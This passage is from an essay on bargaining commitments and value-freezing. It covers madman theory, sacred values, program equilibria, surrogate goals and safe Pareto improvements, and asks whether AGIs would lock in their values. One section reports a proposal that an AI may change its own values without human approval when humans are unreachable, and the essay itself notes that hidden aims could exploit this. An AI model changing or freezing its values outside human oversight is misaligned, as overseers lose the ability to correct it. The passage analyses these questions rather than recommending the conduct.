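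Snyder and Borghard reply to this objection that some punishment should still be visible, because a threat gains credibility from audience costs only if the leader runs some risk of incurring them, and leaders do sometimes abandon threats. They could not find a clear case in which a public opposed force before a threat and then punished the leader for not using it. This is fairly strong evidence that voters rarely create a commitment that a leader didn't already have, but weaker evidence that binding threats fail when leaders can make them. Statistical studies don't settle the matter, partly because most of the disputes in the standard databases involve no relevant threat.

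Evidence about sincerely fixed aims also has a selection problem. If everyone knows that a country will never give up a certain province, rivals may avoid the subject, in which case no dispute over it enters the data. We see the fixed aim only when a rival misjudged it or was prepared to fight anyway.

### A reputation for madness

Instead of relying on voters, a leader might convince rivals that he himself doesn't care about the consequences. This is the *madman theory*, which Nixon tried to apply. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* explains it using the game of Chicken. The driver of a larger car normally has the advantage, because a crash would hurt the other driver more. That advantage depends on both drivers caring about damage, so a driver who seems not to care can overcome it.

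McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, points out that two different kinds of leader could give this impression. One calculates rationally but has extreme preferences, while the other doesn't act on the expected consequences at all. She also distinguishes leaders who seem mad about one matter from those who seem mad in general, and thinks that an extreme preference confined to one matter is the most useful in coercion. This kind of madness is also the closest to a frozen value. The woman with a horror of accepting less than $80 is sensible about everything else, and a rival can work out exactly what will satisfy her.

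McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested how leaders' reputations for madness affect disputes between states. She measured these reputations by the adjectives that news reports applied to leaders, and used each year's reputation to predict disputes in the next year. She later corrected an error in one variable, and the results given here are the corrected ones.

The first test concerned deterrence. Across 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of states, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were significantly more likely to face a military threat or attack. A slight reputation also increased the risk, though much less. The result for strong reputations held in nearly all of her alternative tests.

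The second test measured whether the target responded with military action of its own in 759 disputes that had already begun. Targets did so 42% of the time. A rough calculation from the study's estimates puts the rate at nearly 60% when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation for madness had no clear effect overall, but it made resistance less likely when the leader's state held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military capabilities.

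So a weak state whose leader has a reputation for slight madness may do better in disputes that it starts. But it should be careful about relying on this reputation, which also seems to make others more likely to attack. McManus found that madness harms deterrence more the weaker the state is.

The estimate for strongly mad leaders who start disputes is less secure than the one for deterrence. These leaders account for only about 14 of the 759 disputes (roughly 2%), and Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il appear repeatedly among the cases that most affect the estimate. The effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years instead of using the previous year's. Threatening behaviour may also explain both the reputation and the resistance, since a ruler who menaces his neighbours will be called mad and will also face military opposition. Statistical controls can remove only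 part of this confounding.

### The promise behind the threat

A more frightening leader can meet more resistance because his target must believe not only that he will carry out his threat if it refuses, but also that he will leave it alone if it complies. According to the summary of a talk on *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a leader's perceived madness makes his threats more credible but makes it harder for him to commit to peace, especially when his reputation for madness is very strong.

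An invented example shows how the two effects compete. A leader demands 20 from a neighbour and threatens a war in which the neighbour would lose 50. If he seems sane, the neighbour puts the chance of war after a refusal at 10%, so it expects to lose only 5 by refusing, and it refuses. If he seems mad, it puts the chance at 80% and expects to lose 40 by refusing, so it should pay the 20 if paying would prevent the war. But if it thinks there is a 50% chance that he will attack even after being paid, it expects to lose 45 by paying, and it does better to refuse, as it does whenever that chance is above 40%.

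McManus thinks this is the most likely reason for her results in disputes already under way, because madness does more harm when the leader's state is relatively powerful and so better able to make further demands. Her deterrence results fit this explanation less well, because there madness does more harm to weak states. Samuel Seitz, interviewed in the Cato Institute's *Do Madman Tactics Work?*, also lists reassurance, signalling and credibility as problems that defeat the tactic.

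A value frozen for bargaining could avoid this problem if it were narrow and easy for rivals to verify. A rival needn't fear a second demand if it can verify that an agent will refuse less than $80 and wants nothing beyond the agreed share. An emotional or erratic leader doesn't provide that assurance. A rival who is unsure what the agent wants may doubt both that the agent will fight and that it will stop making demands.

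A leader who only pretends to be mad also has to convince foreign adversaries without alarming the public at home. Survey experiments on the madman theory have found limited advantages against foreign adversaries and significant drawbacks at home. Nixon tried to manage this through secrecy. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), an opinion article about US policy towards Iran, argues that Donald Trump does openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret. If so, rivals have good reason to suspect that he is pretending. The article also describes repeated claims of imminent peace followed by more military action. Even if Iran believed every threat, this pattern would give it little reason to think that yielding would prevent further attacks.

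Most of this evidence can't distinguish leaders who chose to seem mad from those who really had extreme aims. McManus measured what observers thought, and observers may often have been wrong. In her data, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond with force when someone else started a dispute, which would be surprising if they really didn't care about consequences.

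### Values that are not for sale

Sacred values are closer to truly frozen values, because the people who hold them aren't trying to get a better deal. Psychologists call a value *sacred* when someone refuses to trade it for any amount of money or other material benefit. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied such refusals among 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students.

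Each participant judged a hypothetical peace deal. In one version, their own side gave up something many of them held sacred, such as part of the land of Israel or the refugees' right of return. A second version added a material benefit. In a third, the other side also made a painful symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values.

Participants who held the issue sacred liked the second deal less than the first, though an ordinary bargainer should prefer it because it contains everything in the first and more. The added benefit made them angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession reduced both reactions, even though it had no monetary value.

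Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) found a similar reaction in *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program*. For a small minority of Iranians, the nuclear programme had become sacred, and economic rewards and penalties each increased their disapproval of a deal to give it up. This extends the finding to a much newer value, but it isn't an independent replication because the two research teams overlapped.

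Participants were answering hypothetical questions, and it is easy to say one would reject a fortune. Still, they had much less reason to exaggerate than they would have had in real talks, because no negotiator was waiting to improve the offer. Their hostility also makes haggling an unlikely explanation, since someone holding out for a higher price would normally welcome a first bid.

A rival who discovers that offering money makes things worse has a reason to stop offering it. He may offer recognition or an apology instead, or he may decide that no deal is possible and prepare to fight. If someone froze the value to get richer, neither response necessarily serves that goal. Sacred values do protect their holders from being bought, which is part of the purpose of strategic freezing. But the experiments measured attitudes to a deal, not the terms anyone obtained, and they give more reason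 to expect conflict than generous offers.

### Fanatics and the limits of calculation

A fanatic takes this further. He is so certain of his aim that evidence and argument can't change his mind, and he often regards his opponents as evil. His threats are more credible than other people's because he really would rather fight than compromise. That credibility may get him excellent terms from a flexible rival, but it makes bargaining more likely to fail when his rival is equally immovable, and frequent failures won't make him more flexible.

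The 100-unit game shows the difference between him and a strategist. When all bargainers are strategists, 20% freeze at 60, and 4% of meetings end with nothing for either side. If 10% of the population are fanatics who would insist on 60 no matter what, strategists freeze less often, so the total share insisting on 60 remains 20%. Fanatics increase conflict only when they make up more than 20% of the population.

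If half the population are fanatics, a quarter of all meetings end with both sides getting nothing. The fanatics then average 30 each and the flexible bargainers 45. A strategist would regret having frozen his values, but a fanatic wouldn't, since he never adopted his aim to get better terms. He may also want something that can't be divided, such as the other side's conversion or disappearance, which leaves no 40 for a flexible rival to accept.

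## Ways to bind oneself without freezing one's values

Most of the bargains in the earlier examples required inflexibility about one matter for a limited time, but a fanatic can never get his flexibility back. A woman dividing $100 with a rival only has to refuse less than $80 until the rival agrees. If she permanently makes herself loathe low offers, she will also refuse them in later bargains where her original values would favor accepting. She has no strategic reason to freeze her values if a narrower commitment would convince her rival equally well.

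One way to narrow a commitment is to give it an end date. In the game where two sides divide 100 units, suppose A binds itself to insist on 60 for a fixed period, and the sides will split the units equally if the period runs out. B can have 40 now or 50 later. If B values a unit received next year 10% less than one received now, it should wait only if the period is shorter than about 25 months. To get 80, A would have to bind itself for nearly nine years. For either demand, binding itself for longer than necessary would gain A nothing.

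End dates have a drawback when both sides use them. If both insist on 60 for just over 25 months, each then gets 50, which is worth about 40 today. A side therefore loses almost nothing by committing against a committed rival, and it gains 10 by committing against a flexible one, so both sides will nearly always commit. They never get stuck for good, but each ends up with about 40, compared with an average of 48 when commitments were permanent.

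### Contracts and forfeits

The house buyer's $5,000 bet limits what he will pay for one house without changing his tastes. He can also break the commitment if he has made a serious mistake. Suppose he learns that the house is worth $30,000 to him and that the owner won't sell for less than $17,000. He can pay the price, lose the bet, and still be $8,000 better off. If he had instead given himself a fixed aversion to paying more than $16,000, he might have turned the deal down.

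A forfeit fails if the person who would receive it agrees to waive it, or if nobody can enforce it. States and very powerful AI systems may have no court above them. They could deposit the money in advance with someone both sides trust, but few neutral parties could hold a sum large enough to matter in a dispute over a province.

### Machines that retaliate

An agent that wants to deter raids could install a device that retaliates automatically, instead of acquiring a desire for revenge. The device fixes one response to one kind of event, and its owner can remain as forgiving as before in everything else.

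The best-known real system of this kind is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), it was only partly automatic. Soviet leaders would have had to activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and detected nuclear explosions, officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered and rejected a version without the officers. Much of what outsiders know comes from former officers and designers, so some details remain uncertain.

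The officers were a safeguard against false alarms, but they also made retaliation less certain, since they might have refused to launch. A bigger problem for deterrence was that the system was secret, and a rival can't be deterred by a device it doesn't know about. Most people in the West first heard of it in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times*. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought it had a different benefit. In his view, leaders who knew that retaliation would still be possible after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

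False alarms limit when this substitute is worth using. Suppose an owner would certainly lose 30 in a raid without the device. The device would prevent the raid, but a false alarm would start a feud in which he loses 1,000. It is worth installing only if the chance of a false alarm is below 3%. A vengeful person can also be mistaken about who attacked him, but unlike the device, he can stop to check before retaliating.

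### Delegates with fixed instructions

A delegate can be much more flexible than a machine that retaliates. The owner of the mineral-water firm fixed only the basis of her manager's pay and let him decide how much to sell. She could keep her own values and write a different contract the following year.

Fixed instructions go wrong when circumstances change. Suppose a union forbids its negotiator to accept less than $2 an hour, and the firm then loses its largest customer and can pay no more than $1.80. The workers lose their jobs if the negotiator can't ask for new instructions. But letting him ask gives the firm a reason to claim it can't pay $2 even when it can. An exception for proven insolvency would help, as long as the firm can't fake the proof.

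### Programs that read each other's code

A commitment can also depend on what the other side has committed to. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, he gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect.

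Now suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. A submits: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." The table shows the outcomes for various programs B could submit.

| B's program | A's program | B's program then | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as A's | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
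| Always cooperate | Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 1 |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | 2 | 2 |

If B submits any program that differs from A's, A's program defects and B gets at most 2. B therefore does best to submit the same program, and so does A if B has submitted it. Both players would still prefer 4 to 3 and haven't come to like cooperating, and they can submit quite different programs next time.

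In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) attributes this general approach to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Oesterheld considers the identical-program version too fragile for practical use, because both programs defect if one player's program contains an extra space.

His alternative simulates how the other program would respond to it, instead of comparing texts, and copies that response. With a small probability, say 5%, it skips the simulation and cooperates. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs takes the 5% option and cooperates. The programs above it in the chain copy that choice, so both players cooperate. A player who always defects against this program gets 4 only 5% of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.1, which is worse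 than the 3 he would get by cooperating.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that in any two-person game, simple conditional commitment devices can support every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what he could secure for himself. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 2, so the possible results include both 3 each and the average from a coin toss between mutual cooperation and A alone defecting, which is 3.5 for A and 2 for B.

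The players still have to choose among these results. In the 100-unit game, every division from 0–100 to 100–0 is possible, so the theorem doesn't settle the original dispute. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a post on conflict between AI systems, likewise argues that conditional commitments let agents reach an outcome they already agree on, but don't necessarily settle which outcome that should be.

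DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* how programs that read each other can still clash. For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to employer A and 1 to employer B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the employers don't meet, each gets 0.

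Suppose each assistant is one of two types. An absolute assistant always insists on its employer's favourite slot, while a conditional one insists unless it finds that the other assistant will never give way. Insisting absolutely gets 3 against a conditional assistant and nothing against an absolute one, while accepting the other's favourite slot gets 1 for certain. If each employer thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other's assistant is conditional, both submit absolute assistants and the meeting never happens. This happens even though each assistant could have read the other's code, because its author had told it not to react.

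### Treaties that AI systems enforce

States could extend conditional commitments to their armed forces. Forethought describes a treaty under which two countries build all their military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots to uphold the agreed terms. They would store copies of the original enforcing system and periodically reload them to check that its successors still had the same goals.

Such a treaty freezes the enforcers' values but lets the values of the two countries' people change. Forethought thinks that some such treaties would benefit both countries by sparing them wars and economic conflict, and that they needn't be permanent. The countries could also include a clause allowing them to end the treaty by mutual agreement. They could use it if a drafting mistake hurt both sides, but if one side gained from the mistake, it could refuse to end the treaty.

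Each country must be able to verify that the other has no forces outside the treaty, and that the enforcing systems have no other aims. Forethought expects this to be possible in principle once researchers can fully understand what an AI system's weights represent. Current auditing methods fall well short of that. The countries must also agree on terms before any system can enforce them, so a treaty helps most when the obstacle is distrust and least when both sides want the same land.

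### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to make failed bargaining less damaging without settling who should get what. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

In the earlier blackmail example, the blackmailer demanded 20 and threatened to do 100 in damage, which would cost him 5 to carry out. Suppose the woman leaves such demands to a delegate that refuses 30% of them. She loses 20 when the delegate pays and 100 when it refuses, so she loses 44 on average and the blackmailer gains 12.5.

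Now she gives the delegate a new goal, which is to avoid hearing a certain tune on the radio. The delegate hates the tune slightly more than it would hate the 100 worth of damage, but she doesn't mind it. The blackmailer can broadcast the tune for 4, so he threatens to do that instead. If the delegate still refuses 30% of the time, the blackmailer gains 12.8 on average. She loses only the payments, which average 14, because the broadcast doesn't harm her when the delegate refuses.

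The delegate must give in to the new threat about as often as to the old one. If it refused more often, the blackmailer would go back to threatening real damage, and if it gave in more often, blackmail would become more profitable. Blackmail would also become more profitable if the new threat, the broadcast, cost the blackmailer almost nothing. He would then gain nearly 14, and some people who had not thought blackmail worthwhile might take it up.

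A surrogate goal is a deliberate change of values, since the delegate comes to hate something its designer doesn't. But the change is modest, because the designer keeps her own values and, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, the delegate needn't change its preferences broadly as long as it reliably responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.

### Playing the same game for lower stakes

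A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the general idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each can send its army to claim the desert or keep its army at home to defend its borders.

| | B claims | B stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| A claims | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A stays at home | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. If the commissions play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each claims the desert a quarter of the time. War breaks out in one case in sixteen, and each country gets 0.75 on average.

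The parliaments can do better by giving both commissions new public instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, but each may claim the desert by sending its country's leader there. If both leaders turn up, the commissions must treat this as if it were as bad as war, perhaps because the parliaments will cut their pay accordingly. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should choose the same way. But when both claim the desert, the true result is 1 for each country instead of −3, which raises the average to 1.

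Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's. If only one gives up its army, the other can invade, gaining 5 while the unarmed country loses 5.

The arrangement works only if the commissions undervalue deadlock. In the 100-unit game, raising the deadlock payoff from zero to 20 each made both sides worse off, because they then froze more often, and the average result fell from 48 to 46.7. If delegates make the decision and still treat deadlock as worth nothing, they will freeze a fifth of the time, as before, and the average result will rise to 48.8.

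This improvement is "safe" because the parliaments don't need to know how often their commissions would have gone to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail in practice. A commission might hesitate to send soldiers but readily send a president, even if its pay is the same in both cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can affect how people play, but leave these effects out of their model.

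Sometimes one party can make the change alone. In another of their examples, two owners' robots share a resource. Owner 1's robot always does better by stealing from it, so Owner 2's robot guards it, which slows both robots down. Owner 1 can forbid her robot to steal and adjust its goals so that it chooses between projects exactly as before. Owner 2's robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and each owner gains at least 1 whichever projects the robots choose.

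If only one owner can commit, she might try to seize the best result for herself. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other owner may resist this, out of anger or to protect his reputation, but has no similar reason to resist a change that benefits him.

Under their assumptions, deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the parties can create new outcomes, such as lotteries, instead of restricting the existing options. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the approach to someone who chooses which game other people will play but can't predict how they will play it.

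### Simulating a war

Another improvement is to keep the original demands and change only what happens when they clash. Two countries could hold a lottery for a territory instead of fighting over it, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war. Or they could simulate the war and honour the result.

The two countries need to agree roughly on their odds of winning a war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 60% chance. If a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 40. Both would prefer a lottery that gives A a 55% chance and B a 45% chance. If the damage to each side would be only 10, they expect 60 and 50, and no lottery can satisfy both. Each country may also suspect the other of exaggerating its strength to get better odds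 in the lottery.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe programs that could carry out such an arrangement. Each program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and a rule for replacing wasteful outcomes. It checks whether the other program also has such a rule and computes what the two ordinary strategies would do. If the strategies would clash and both rules give the same replacement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their ordinary strategies. The two assistants could use this method to meet in the third slot instead of missing each other.

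The outcome that replaces a threatened one doesn't have to be peaceful. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They keep these demands but agree that if talks fail, they will fight for control without the device.

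### Why a side might refuse

Both parties do better in every clash, but one might still refuse because it worries that the other will bargain harder once a clash is less dangerous.

Suppose war would leave each side with −50. Your rival plans to demand 60 and thinks there is a 90% chance you will yield, so its expected payoff is 49. You then propose replacing war with a deadlock that leaves each side with 0. If your rival thinks you are still as likely to yield, its expected payoff rises to 54. If it thinks the chance has fallen to 50% because you have less to fear, its expected payoff falls to 30, and it should refuse your proposal.

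You could reassure your rival by proving that its participation won't change your demands, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls participation independence. It also considers a stricter condition, that your demands are the same as if you had known from the start that your rival would refuse to participate. For example, you might settle on demanding 60 because you expect your rival to participate, and then demand 60 even if it doesn't. If you would have demanded 50 had you known it would refuse, you meet the first condition but not the stricter one.

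A side might also fear that a rival who refuses the arrangement will bargain harder against anyone who has accepted it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that this won't happen, and then prove that each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate as by refusing.

The players may still disagree about the replacement. For example, A may want to replace war with a 60–40 split, while B wants 40–60. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. Under further assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. A player can safely offer its rival this minimum payoff because it is no more than the rival would have got by surrendering completely.

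The guarantee is valuable only when fighting is worse than surrender. The two employers each get at least 1 instead of nothing. In the 100-unit game, the guarantee adds nothing because total surrender and deadlock both leave a side with nothing. If war would leave each side with −50, the guarantee spares each side a loss of 50. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may get no more than this minimum, however many times they renegotiate.

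### What researchers have yet to settle

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats several of these assumptions as open problems in its agenda. The proofs assume that players commit independently and at the same time, but a real AI system might announce its commitment first to influence others. The Center says unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds in that case, but it hasn't checked this precisely.

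The assumption that nobody punishes participants may also be too optimistic. An AI system might fear that learning detailed information about its rivals would make the system itself easier to exploit. It might then check only whether they accept safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from those that do. The agenda also identifies a flaw in DiGiovanni and colleagues' main program. The program offers its fallback even to a rival that renegotiates aggressively, so that rival has little to lose. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, though the Center has yet to confirm it.

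Proving what one *would* have demanded is harder still. A rival can read a finished program, but the decision it distrusts may have come earlier, when someone chose which demand to put into the program. The Center wants to know whether a surrogate goal could avoid this difficulty. If an AI system has a surrogate goal and full control of the bargaining, a rival might need to verify only the change of goal.

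Timing would then matter. A system that adopts the goal first and then chooses its demands will be as cautious as someone with a real stake in the threats. If its designers choose the demands after deciding that the threats will target something they don't care about, they may choose reckless ones. Another unsolved question is why agents should compare a safe Pareto improvement only with one default way of bargaining, when they might prefer some third strategy to both.

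### When a ban on changing values backfires

Developers have good reasons to forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this rule could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when it needs one. In the Center's example, a war between AI systems has wiped out humanity, so nobody is left to give approval. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult humans.

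The Center thinks this exception would add very little risk. That seems right only if the system can reliably tell that humans are unreachable and that the proposed change is a surrogate goal. A system with hidden aims could misuse both conditions. Developers could reduce the risk by approving particular surrogate goals in advance, or by letting the system give such goals to a delegate while its own values stay the same.

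An agent that has already frozen all its values for strategic reasons is worse off than one under a ban, since nobody can grant it an exception. It could still build a delegate with a surrogate goal, unless its frozen values forbid that too. An agent that freezes its values early to win a commitment race may therefore be unable to use a surrogate goal to make the resulting conflict less harmful.

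### Going over the delegate's head

A rival who can't move a delegate can put pressure on its principal. Suppose a delegate has instructions to refuse anything under 80 out of 100, but its principal can change those instructions with a phone call. The rival offers the principal 50. The principal prefers 50 to nothing, so it changes the instructions. A rival who foresees this can ignore the delegate's instructions from the start. On this argument, delegation only moves the weakness from the delegate to the principal, and a principal that wants to be immovable has to freeze its own values.

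The argument is sound when the principal can change the instructions easily and in time. It fails if the bargain ends before the principal can intervene, as in a single ultimatum game where the delegate must answer at once, or if the principal has given the only key to someone who won't sell it.

Even a lock that the principal can break may be strong enough. In this example, the principal must lose more by breaking it than the 50 it would gain. Against the blackmailer, the loss must exceed 80, which is also how strong the victim's loathing of submission had to be. But a lock affects only what the delegate controls.

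That limit is a weakness. If a delegate guards a bank account, a blackmailer can threaten the principal's house and demand a painting instead. A principal that expects many threats of kinds it can't predict would need a new safeguard for each, and would have to negotiate while setting each one up. The case for changing the principal itself is therefore strongest for a state that can rewrite its own laws, or an AI system that controls its own code and can build new delegates whenever it likes.

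Even then, the principal would have to freeze an aversion to giving in, since freezing an ordinary goal would leave it as open to threats as before. The threatener could then pressure whoever can replace the principal, such as a country's voters or the owner of an AI system's original weights. This stops only when the threatener reaches someone who can't change the party below them, or would lose too much by doing so.

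Either a frozen aversion or an external lock can stop the pressure, and the better choice is usually the one the rival can check more easily. With present methods, an AI system could show that it has handed money to a third party, or that changing a delegate's instructions requires two signatures, more easily than it could prove that it has no remaining wish to give in.

Freezing an ordinary goal still helps against a rival that is waiting for the goal to change, as in the dispute over a province, but a long external lock may be enough. Suppose the state's delegates can refuse to discuss the province for thirty years. If the rival values the future 10% less for each year of delay, getting the province in thirty years is worth only about 4% as much to it as getting it today, so it has little reason to wait. At 1% a year, the figure is about 74%, and the lock would have to last much longer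 to discourage waiting.

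## Whether rivals with advanced AI would freeze their values

People today have no reliable way to freeze their own values. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that we can change our preferences only in clumsy ways, such as finding new friends, reading different things, meditating or taking drugs, and that the results aren't always what we expected. Changing a belief at will is harder still. Developers can train a preference into an AI model more directly, but they can't yet prove that no other aim remains, and anyone who keeps the old weights can undo the training.

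MacAskill expects people to gain much finer control over their own preferences, an ability he calls strong self-modification. A mind that runs on a computer stores its preferences in code or weights, so someone who understood it well enough could change one preference precisely. Biological people might eventually do something similar by altering their neurons and neurotransmitters.

The reasons he gives for using it are unrelated to bargaining. His zealot wants to be certain, and his party extremist wants to prove his loyalty. Other people might give in to social pressure to make themselves abhor whatever their community condemns, such as views it regards as racist or communist. Like a strategist, the extremist and the conformist freeze a value partly for an audience, but their audience is their own side. These are plausible reasons to expect some people to freeze their values, but they aren't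 evidence that anyone would do it to get better terms from a rival.

### How long a value could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values, and to build institutions that pursue them, for millions of years and plausibly trillions. It is by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, whom Omohundro credited with the idea of adding a visible taste for revenge.

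Storing the values is the easy part. A digital system can keep several copies of each piece of data and use the version that most copies share. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted and the errors are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies in different places protects against local disasters.

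It is harder to stop values from changing as a system learns. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if the same is true of AI systems, new experiences might occasionally shift their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could brief many copies in different ways and compare their answers, besides reloading original copies as in the AI-enforced treaties. As a last resort, it could keep its systems away from any argument that might change their values, even if this meant ending progress in philosophy.

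Their claims are about what is feasible, and they only briefly discuss whether anyone would do it. They accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. Their case for extreme stability also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which would have no rival to bargain with. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, pointed to a similar gap by asking whether values would still last if several immortal entities with conflicting values fought each other.

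### One power, a few rivals or many

Miller and colleagues expect an AGI's reasons for changing its values to depend on how many other agents can affect it.

According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant AGI has no strategic reason to freeze anything, with one possible exception. An AGI that controlled the solar system might still expect to meet equals elsewhere in the universe, and might treat life on Earth well to show them what it values. That is a weak reason to freeze a value soon, because the models Finnveden and colleagues cite put first contact billions of years away.

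An AGI with a few powerful rivals has more reason to change its values, and Miller and colleagues think it probably would. This case is the closest to two superpowers with advanced AI, but such a rivalry may not last long. MacAskill thinks that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would probably leave one country or coalition far ahead of the rest. If he is right, rivals would have a strategic reason to freeze their values only until one of them pulled ahead, but any demand the winner had already frozen to impress its rivals would remain after that.

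The third case is a crowded environment in which many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive, all have the same technology, and falling slightly behind is fatal. Miller and colleagues compare it to a story one of them tells his students. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, for help. He destroys the remaining food and offers to permanently free from hunger the 70% of people who mutilate themselves the most. Unless the people can agree on a limit, nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to the point of death.

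AGIs might mutilate their values in the same way. Suppose 100 machines have only enough resources for 70 to survive, and the resources go to those that other machines trust most. A machine earns trust by devoting part of its utility function to treating its partners well. If every machine devotes 50%, one that devotes 51% is safe, so the others have to go higher, and the figure approaches 100%. If they all agreed to stop at 20%, just as many would survive, and each would keep 80% of its utility function for its original goals. But a machine could cheat by devoting more than 20% in a way that only one neighbour can see.

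Miller and colleagues think this competition might push all surviving AGIs towards nearly the same utility function, but they stress that it might not. The best values near a black hole could differ from those in intergalactic space. Aggressive machines might also do well among passive ones but badly among each other, in which case both kinds would survive, as freezers and flexible bargainers do in the 100-unit game.

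Even if the machines' values converged, the machines wouldn't necessarily freeze them early. A machine that froze its share at 50% would die once the others reached 51%. Yet partners trust a change only if they expect it to last, so the machine needs a value that is hard to reverse but can still move in the direction competition requires. Miller and colleagues' argument therefore supports frequent changes of values under fierce competition more clearly than permanent ones.

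### A decision about whether to freeze

With a single powerful rival, the decision is easier to work out. Suppose one side in the 100-unit game is considering freezing a refusal to accept less than 60. It gets 60 only if the rival is flexible and believes the freeze is real. If the rival doesn't believe it and insists on an even split, the frozen side refuses and both get nothing. They also get nothing if the rival has frozen the same demand.

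Let *b* be the chance that a flexible rival believes the freeze and *f* the chance that the rival is flexible. On average, freezing is worth 60*bf* and staying flexible is worth 50*f* + 40(1 − *f*), because a side that stays flexible gets 50 from a flexible rival and 40 from a frozen one.

If the rival is 95% likely to be flexible and the freeze is 95% likely to be believed, freezing is worth 54.15 and staying flexible is worth 49.5. Freezing is therefore better only if the ability to correct the value later is worth less than the difference, 4.65. If the freeze is only 80% likely to be believed, freezing is never better. Even against a rival certain to be flexible, freezing is worth 48, compared with 50 from an even split.

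| Chance that the rival is flexible | Chance of being believed needed to break even | Gain from freezing if belief is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 10 |
| 95% | 87% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 91% | 5 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 |

These figures leave out the value of being able to correct the demand later. Suppose the side thinks there is a 10% chance that it will later regard the frozen demand as a serious mistake that loses it 50 by its original values. The expected loss is 5, more than the 4.65 it would gain.

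These chances of being believed may be less demanding than they look, because the rival doesn't have to be certain that the freeze is real. He can take 40 or hold out for 50, so he should give way once he thinks the freeze is more than 20% likely to be real. A 95% chance of being believed means that the side is 95% sure of raising his estimate above 20%. If freezing is rare and easy to fake, raising it even that far may be impossible.

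The calculation also assumes that the value will affect only this bargain, but a permanent refusal to accept less than 60 would bring gains in some later bargains and cause others to fail.

### The advantage of moving first

Early commitment is more tempting when failing to agree would be a disaster for the rival. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning a race for decisive power. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would be left with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

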